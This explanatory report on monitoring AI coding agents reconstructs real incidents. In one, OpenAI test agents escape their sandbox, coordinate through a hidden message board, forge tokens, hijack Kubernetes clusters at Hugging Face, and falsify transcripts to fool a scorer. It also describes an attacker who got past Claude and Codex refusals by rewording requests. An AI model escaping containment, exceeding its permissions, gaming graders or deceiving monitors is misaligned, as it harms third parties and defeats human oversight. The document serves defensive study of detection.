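Most prompts describe what to do but not what to avoid. To test the effect, Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included a declaration of what the user had agreed to. No runs went out of scope with the declaration, but 17.1% did without it (13 of 76 pairs, calculated from the published statistics). The researchers think the agent was matching the declaration's wording instead of working out the limits for itself. That may be part of the explanation, but the declaration also contains information, and a human contractor would make fewer mistakes with a list of what to leave alone.

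The harness also affected how often agents went out of scope. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs across the whole benchmark, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. The scenarios all contain traps, so these aren't rates for everyday work. Even so, a monitor that treats every out-of-scope action as a sign of attack will often be wrong.

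A policy sets limits in advance for every task. Zenity calls for "least agency", which means restricting not only what an agent can access but also what it may do on its own, in what order and under whose oversight. Lim and Neo tested a simple policy in a scenario where the agent had to edit a locked file. GPT-5.6 Terra got round the lock more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro or Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. When the project's CLAUDE.md file explicitly prohibited this, Terra and DeepSeek stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi sometimes continued.

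The written rule also makes the reviewer's job easier, because it makes unlocking a file a clear breach when it might otherwise be a reasonable guess at what the user wanted. But a monitor shouldn't take its policy from a file in the repository, where a contributor or the agent might be able to change it.

Reviewers can consider circumstances that nobody foresaw, but they don't always agree. Qu and colleagues had 50 runs labelled again and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

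κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.73 means that the two sets of labels agree on about 89% of runs. That is good, but these were staged tasks with limits the researchers had already defined, so agreement on real sessions could easily be lower. Lim and Neo let their automated judges mark a verdict as a "tough call", which seems sensible for any monitor because it separates borderline cases from clear ones.

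### How a prompt helps a reviewer, and how it misleads

If an agent opens a developer's AWS key file when the prompt asked only for a change to a web page's colours, the reviewer has good reason to look further.

Lim and Neo cite an incident from OpenAI's internal monitoring. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running. When the job stalled, the agent copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it. The copying alone might be routine administration or theft, but a reviewer who has read the prompt knows that the agent was pursuing the user's aim by a method the user hadn't authorised.

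Session records can also reveal misuse that nobody noticed at the time. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed transcripts from its cybersecurity tests and discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

A vague prompt gives a monitor less help in telling whether an action was authorised. "Keep it running" could arguably cover a restart, a new server or a copied token. Even a question can leave it unclear whether the user wants a change. A developer who asks why a page is slow may be pleased to find it fixed, or annoyed that the agent touched it. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, where the user asks only how or why something works, Kimi K3 exceeded the request about twice as often as the next-highest model.

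After a prompt injection, a reviewer who reads only the prompt will find that the agent exceeded its scope, but won't learn why.

Finally, the user may lie about being authorised. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found unverified claims of ownership or permission in prompt logs left behind by several criminal operators, including one that the operator's own data contradicted.

### A tunnel on a developer's Mac

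In July 2026, Elastic investigated a developer's Mac with Claude Code installed. The case shows how much an analyst can learn from endpoint evidence without seeing the user's prompt. Two separate searches led Elastic to the machine, one starting from a domain with a poor reputation and the other from a group of related endpoint alerts.

The machine had been triggering alerts for days. On 20 July, the sensor classified a VPN program as malicious, though legitimate commercial software can also be classified this way. On 21 July, a Python script in a temporary folder contacted an analytics service, apparently to retrieve data. That day, a general-purpose utility modified Claude Code's project memory, a file of notes the agent keeps between sessions. The agent may have been updating the file through the shell. On 22 July, AI tools on the machine began launching many more programs than before.

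The main activity came on 23 July. It involved reverse tunnels, in which a program on the laptop connects out to a tunnel service, and the service publishes a web address that leads back to the laptop. Nobody has to open a port in the firewall. Elastic divides the activity into four stages:

| Stage | Evidence | Elastic rule that fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fewer approvals | Claude Code ran with settings that bypass permission prompts | None listed |
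| 2. Login | Shell commands waited for a login page at a tunnel address, sent a user name and password, and fetched figures on spending | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain |
| 3. Tunnel | A Cloudflare tunnel program made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service |
| 4. Persistence | New LaunchAgents, which macOS starts automatically when a user logs in, kept the tunnels running, and one checked them every minute | Persistence via GenAI Tool |

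The session also searched for related running processes, which set off a low-severity discovery rule. No single rule covered the whole sequence. Elastic has a rule for agents started with approvals off, but doesn't list it among the alerts for this machine.

Elastic leaves two explanations open. The developer may have built a small dashboard for advertising figures and asked the agent to make it available remotely, or somebody may have been using the agent to maintain access to the laptop. Sending passwords to an anonymous tunnel address and repeatedly trying to reach a login page both resemble malware contacting its controller. One status message was in Russian, but this is weak evidence of a foreign attacker because many developers write Russian.

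Elastic doesn't establish which machine ran the localhost.run tunnel. Its second stage includes a login through that tunnel service, before the Cloudflare tunnel appears in the third, so another tunnel must already have been running on this laptop or another machine. One of the new LaunchAgents had a name matching localhost.run's web addresses, which suggests that the laptop ran that tunnel too and the agent was testing its own work. Elastic also didn't capture the command that started the Cloudflare program, so it reconstructed a typical one.

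The dashboard explanation seems somewhat more likely, because the LaunchAgents shared one application's name and the agent fetched business figures from that application instead of searching the laptop for secrets. But an intruder who had taken over the developer's session could have produced the same records.

The developer's prompt might have shown whether the agent followed instructions, but not whether the developer was authorised to give them. Even if the activity was innocent, a laptop was exposing an internal administration page to the whole internet, protected by a password that appeared in process records, and the tunnels would have reopened after a restart. Most companies would want to know about that, so the alerts were useful either way. This is the best argument for keeping outcome detection active for a trusted agent.

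### A thousand sessions from a stolen agent

A month earlier, researchers at OALABS had evidence that did include the full prompts. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how an attacker broke into a server owned by a friend of the researchers and used it to attack other organisations. The friend downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the server. Claude Code and Codex had been running there, so the directory contained more than 1,000 session logs, with prompts, tool use, the models' reasoning and any refusals on policy grounds.

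The logs covered breaches of at least 14 companies. The operator told the agents that his work was authorised, and often gave only brief instructions. Claude then looked for exposed services, wrote programs to exploit their weaknesses and collected data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. For each successful break-in, it wrote a report on how it had gained access and what the stolen data might be worth.

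The logs also showed that the operator's installation of Claude Code had belonged to a web developer, who used it on a rented server. An attacker compromised that server on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole installation to another machine on 16 February. OALABS could date these events because Claude had taken part in the compromise and its logs had recorded it. The working directory also held archives of other stolen copies of Claude, so stealing them was probably a habit.

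Anyone who treated the installation's logs as one person's work would have blamed the developer for the attacks. But the abrupt change from website design to attacks on companies was a strong warning sign. A monitor that compared new sessions with old ones could have detected this change without determining whether any particular attack was authorised.

The models' safeguards did little to stop the operator. Across all the sessions, Claude refused on policy grounds nine times and Codex once, and he usually got past a refusal by rewording his request. Most refusals came when he asked how to make money from stolen data. These refusals were reasonable because a genuine security test doesn't involve selling the client's data. Claude also refused several requests from OALABS researchers who were using it to build a tool for analysing these logs. Both models were at least a generation old, so newer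 ones may do better.

The logs don't confirm that the operator sold any data or stole any money, and the estimates of what the data was worth came from Claude. The logs survived only because he ran the agents on somebody else's server and left his files there. He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name. A more careful operator would leave much less behind, so recovered logs probably over-represent careless operators.

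OALABS argues that often the only difference between an authorised test and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report. The tools, the targets and the operator's description of the job can all be the same. In this case, evidence from outside any single request discredited the operator's claim, including the stolen installations, the hacked server and the plans for extortion.

Anyone can claim in a prompt to have permission, so a monitor has to check the claim against something the prompt's writer doesn't control. A company that uses agents for authorised security tests could keep a signed list of targets, dates and responsible staff, and raise an alert when an agent attacks anything else. That would help the company running the agents, but the 14 victims had no access to the prompts and could have detected the intrusions only by their effects on their own systems.

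## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, stage by stage

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Over five days, their actions covered all four stages of misuse. Three investigations have since described those actions in unusual detail.

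### A test with unsolvable tasks

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must write a working attack. It proves its success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without its usual cyber classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Most of the activity in the intrusion came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and never meant to release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran with reduced safeguards and played a smaller part.

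The agents ran in containers with no direct internet access. They installed software packages through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that fetched packages from outside for them. Agents in separate containers used the same copy of Artifactory and could see traces of one another's activity there.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's evaluations included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An agent that couldn't complete its task looked for another way to pass, and Artifactory was one of the few systems it could reach.

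On 8 July, an agent began leaving messages in Artifactory for other agents to find. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used this message board by 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

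### What the agents were after

Hugging Face published its own timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. Schneier (2026) quotes the summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The explanation fits what the agents accessed, since the only customer content was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

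Wijk and colleagues give a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They didn't use this method because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. Their search for information about how the scorer worked led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

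Wijk and colleagues have better evidence about the motive because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer it mostly from the agents' actions. The two explanations also overlap, since a benchmark's private files may contain both solutions and clues about scoring.

### Three investigations and 17,600 actions

| Investigation | Main evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
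| Hugging Face | The agents' logs from an outside server, matched with Hugging Face's own platform logs | Includes only the actions it could recover |
| OpenAI | Records of its test and training runs, and of its own systems | The company was investigating itself, though outside advisers validated key findings |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning, and the message board | Six days on site, with much of the analysis left to AI agents that were often unreliable |

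The investigations weren't fully independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's own report draws on the work of Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage AI companies from allowing such investigations affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

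Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The first took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an account by an IT company, gives the daily totals:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a command channel |
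| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Kubernetes and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials, reaching source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, securing continued access, cleaning up |

The actions peaked on 11 July, the same day Wijk and colleagues found the most activity on the message board. The two sets of records came from different systems, so the match is a useful check. The total is probably too low, because Hugging Face compiled its list of actions mainly from records on one outside server that the agents had hijacked, and some agents reached Hugging Face by other routes.

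Hugging Face's summary also refers to the intruder as a single agent. About 700 agents shared credentials, tools and a launching point, so Hugging Face could not reliably count them from its logs.

### The four stages in the records

Hugging Face lists the logs it used to reconstruct the intrusion but does not say which ones recorded each event. The last column below therefore gives the record, other than the agents' own logs, where each event would normally appear.

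| Stage | What the agents did | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege discovery | Checked whether stolen user accounts could write to the platform | Hugging Face's API log |
| Privilege discovery | Listed the permissions of storage drivers' service accounts | Kubernetes audit log |
| Secret read | Obtained a server's environment variables through a malicious dataset | API and dataset server logs |
| Secret read | Read the secrets stored in the cluster | Kubernetes audit log |
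| Workload identity misuse | Used a machine's identity to request service-account tokens | Kubernetes audit log |
| Workload identity misuse | Forged identity tokens with a stolen signing key | Log of the service that accepted the token |
| Lateral execution | Ran code on 41 dataset servers | Endpoint telemetry, if it covers containers |
| Lateral execution | Created pods with control of their host machines | Kubernetes audit log |
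| Lateral execution | Made the build system run their code | Code host's log and build log |

The intrusion did not follow the order in the table. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted the credentials on the message board. On 11 July, another agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers return the contents of its local files, including environment variables with production credentials. The agent did not need to run its own code on the server for this secret read. Hugging Face's dataset software read the variables, so a rule that flags coding agents or unfamiliar processes would not have detected it.

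An agent first ran commands later that day, by exploiting another weakness in the same software. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code in one container to having administrative control across several clusters.

A broad permission look-up came just before one of the most damaging steps. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* describes how the agents requested the full list of what the storage drivers' accounts could do and learned that those accounts could create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents immediately created a pod with access to its host machine's files and used it to take over the machine. Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained a machine's temporary credentials, but the cluster refused its attempts to list other resources and read stored secrets. These refusals limited the damage and would have been a useful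 signal.

The agents had used a machine's own identity to obtain the storage drivers' tokens. Elastic's rule for new service-account tokens excludes such identities. The drivers' tokens were valid for 24 hours instead of the usual one hour.

In the cluster's secrets, the agents also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. On 12 July, an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account.

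To control the 41 dataset servers, the agents installed a script that checked a public dataset on Hugging Face for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same place. Dataset servers have legitimate reasons to contact Hugging Face's platform, so the destination wouldn't have looked suspicious in a network log. The regular timing might have, since each server would have made 17,280 checks a day. But many ordinary programs also check for work at fixed intervals, so a rule based on timing alone would produce false alarms.

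The agents also set up self-restarting pods across eleven machines, so Hugging Face couldn't have stopped the attack just by deleting pods. According to noze, the agents used a stolen VPN key from another machine outside the company to reach 181 devices on Hugging Face's private network.

On 13 July, they changed a private code repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered an automatic build that ran their code. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. According to OpenAI's report, the pull request was closed without a merge and somebody deleted the branch, so a later review of the repository might find nothing.

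Agents also delegated execution to one another, but on OpenAI's side. One agent coordinated much of the work on the message board and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all assignments. Other agents passed on parts of these assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Hugging Face could see the resulting actions but not the messages that caused them.

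### One credential for several clusters

At 22:43 UTC on 11 July, a stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights on more than one cluster. The credential was for an account used by a connector, an internal service that manages access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face shared this one account across clusters, and a set-up error had put it in `system:masters`, a group with full administrator rights.

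Kubernetes treats members of this group as unrestricted administrators and doesn't check their requests against its permission rules, so narrowing the account's other permissions would have made no difference. Because several clusters accepted the same credential, separating them gave little protection against anyone who held it. The agents found the credential by using a compromised dataset server's token to read a stored secret.

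Anzenna, a security company, lists this account among several weaknesses that a competent human tester would have recognised. Others include a fixed database password in the pod's environment and a signing key in a cluster secret. Hugging Face also called the individual weaknesses familiar. Much of the agents' progress inside Hugging Face came from credentials that worked as configured, although they had used previously unknown flaws to get out of OpenAI's environment.

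OpenAI and Hugging Face describe how much administrator access the agents had differently. According to trackr.live, Hugging Face says the agents held administrator rights on two clusters within one second. OpenAI's summary mentions "administrator-equivalent access" to one cluster and a pod with control of its host machine in another. But the more detailed part of OpenAI's report refers to administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters.

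The two companies are probably counting different things. Hugging Face seems to have counted the clusters where the stolen credential had administrator rights, while OpenAI's summary seems to describe what the agents did in each cluster. OpenAI calls the access in one cluster both administrator-equivalent and "read-only", which makes sense if the agents could have changed anything but only listed what was there.

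Hugging Face's count of two clusters is a safer minimum than one for assessing the damage, because a cluster's owner has to assume that an intruder may have used any right they held. The connector also listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations, but OpenAI doesn't claim that the agents entered all of them.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems:

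| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Its report describes no response at that point |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for network services that accept connections | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
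| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of Artifactory late the day before | Responders took the compromised Artifactory offline, revoked credentials and blocked some routes |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual identity-related requests from Artifactory's roles | OpenAI investigated and stopped ExploitGym |

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the hardest to defend. Responders had already worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The day before, agents had obtained administrator rights in Artifactory, which they kept until 5 July. On-call staff may have let the run continue because a port sweep is normal in a test of hacking ability, but these agents were attacking the system that was supposed to contain them.

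On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and malicious plug-ins, clear signs of a takeover. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board. Some of their colleagues had known about it for more than a week, but the information hadn't reached the people who could have kept the tests switched off.

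No alert at OpenAI identified the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on 19 July came six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face and was triggered by separate activity, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Some of those agents used a different model and had found a signing key and forging tools that earlier agents had left in Artifactory.

OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in an online storage account that the agents had used, and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, and had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail. The strongest evidence linking the two cases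 was that each company had found the same items in its own records.

An even earlier warning sign may have appeared in May. In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers from 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that two outside experts found this consistent with the agents' known behaviour, though nobody found evidence of a breach in May. Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching this activity could have prevented the July attack. That is possible, but OpenAI restarted its tests despite much clearer warnings in June and July.

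### An alert without enough urgency

Hugging Face also had signs of the attack before stopping it. According to SANS, a security training organisation, Hugging Face's systems recorded low-confidence probes during the reconnaissance, but each fell below the threshold for escalation. Later, several of the company's security tools, including its SIEM, produced signals.

The published accounts disagree about whether anything connected these signals in time. noze says correlation was missing, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says correlation revealed the attack. The company's detection system used a language model to sort security events, and the links between those events flagged the compromise. The two accounts can be reconciled if, as techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports, the system correlated the signals but failed to alert the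 on-call team.

This explanation best fits what Hugging Face changed afterwards. The company improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which matters when an attack can spread from one container to several clusters in half a day. The agents first ran code on its servers on Saturday, 11 July, and did most of their damage that weekend. Hugging Face cut their network access on Monday.

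Elastic says its production rules already cover the types of behaviour seen in this intrusion. More rules wouldn't necessarily have helped Hugging Face, though, because it had signals and needed somebody to act on them sooner.

### What a plain search of the logs missed

Much of the agents' traffic was still in the logs after the attack, but it was unreadable because the agents had split their data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. An ordinary search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered, according to noze. Investigators found the rest after reconstructing the key.

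A plain search would have found only a quarter of the recovered passwords and keys, so a company that replaced only those would have left the rest working. The share of everything stolen may be even lower, because nobody can count the secrets that Hugging Face didn't recover. When the extent of a theft is this uncertain, it's safer to replace every credential the compromised systems could reach. Hugging Face began a broader replacement as a precaution.

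Hugging Face was lucky to retrieve the agents' own logs from the hijacked outside server while it was trying to stop the attack. Without them, investigators would have had to rely mostly on the company's platform logs, which recorded the effects of the agents' commands but not necessarily the commands themselves.

Investigators also had to separate real damage from decoy activity in the logs, which SANS describes as cluttered with the agents' monologues and test code that resembled malware. Hugging Face used language models to sort through the logs in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the requests because they contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers, so the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials outside the company.

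### What falsified transcripts mean for evidence

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, to fool the automated scorer they expected to read them. The falsified parts could also mislead an investigator who reads the transcripts later.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Despite the apparent contradiction, both findings could be correct, because an intact log can still be wrong if the system accurately recorded false input. Protecting the log from later editing doesn't prevent this.

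Transcripts are still useful despite this finding. Most of those examined showed no falsification, and according to OpenAI, the models discussed their attempts at deception very openly in their reasoning. But a transcript shouldn't be the only evidence that a particular command ran, especially if the agent controlled the machine it ran on. Endpoint telemetry, cloud audit logs and the target's own records can confirm it. Several claims about this incident are fairly reliable because they have this kind of confirmation, including the credential theft that both companies found independently.

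### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its commercial products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". The claim is plausible for the more blatant actions, but little published evidence supports it.

The first safeguard is the set of cyber classifiers that OpenAI had left off for the test. OpenAI found that they would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym. But ExploitGym asks for attacks, so the classifiers would flag an agent doing its assigned work as well as one attacking a third party, and they would have prevented the incident by blocking the test itself. The finding is therefore weak evidence that they could recognise an agent that oversteps during ordinary software work, where the user never mentions hacking.

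OpenAI also tested the harness and system prompt that Codex uses in production. These could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and the section doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs. Elsewhere, the report attributes a similar reduction, of more than 100-fold, to the ChatGPT harness, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI tested Codex, ChatGPT or both.

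A large relative reduction can also leave a serious risk. If only 1% of the 700 attackers had gone ahead, there would still have been seven, and it took only one agent to find the 14 user credentials and share them. But so few agents would have been less likely to find one another and combine their discoveries, so the danger might have fallen by a larger proportion than the number of attackers.

The most relevant safeguard for coding agents is Codex's auto-review mode, in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions and can block them or ask the user. In another set of preliminary experiments, this second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. An attack with many steps gives the reviewer many chances to detect it, so the reviewer doesn't have to catch every step.

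But OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, and the reviewer only checks some calls. The agents needed only the permissions for installing packages to use the July message board, so auto-review might have missed the start of their collaboration. Detection also isn't enough if people can dismiss the warning, as OpenAI's staff did in June. Auto-review has an advantage here because it can block an action without waiting for the on-call team.

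### How far the test represents ordinary coding agents

The share of agents that joined the attack can't be used to estimate how often coding agents would do so at a typical software company, because the conditions at OpenAI were very different. The agents' job was to attack software, their usual safeguards were off, and many of them had impossible tasks. Tens of thousands of them ran at once. OpenAI had also given some of them far more time to reason than its customers can buy, and it found that agents with more time to work were more likely to join the message board.

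OpenAI's simulation of ordinary Codex tasks is a better guide to frequency. GPT-5.6 Sol's flags there averaged about one per 740 tasks, and they covered many kinds of behaviour much milder than this attack.

Some of the early warning signs came from more ordinary work. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on several online files. It had no internet access, so it tried to exploit a weakness to make Artifactory fetch them, but failed. In another training task, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular time on it, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time from outside the website.

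Neither task involved hacking. The second agent received a reward for succeeding, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. These models were still in training, but ordinary companies also have missing files, broken permissions and package stores that many agents share. An agent that keeps retrying a blocked task overnight there has some of the same reasons to look for a way around the block.
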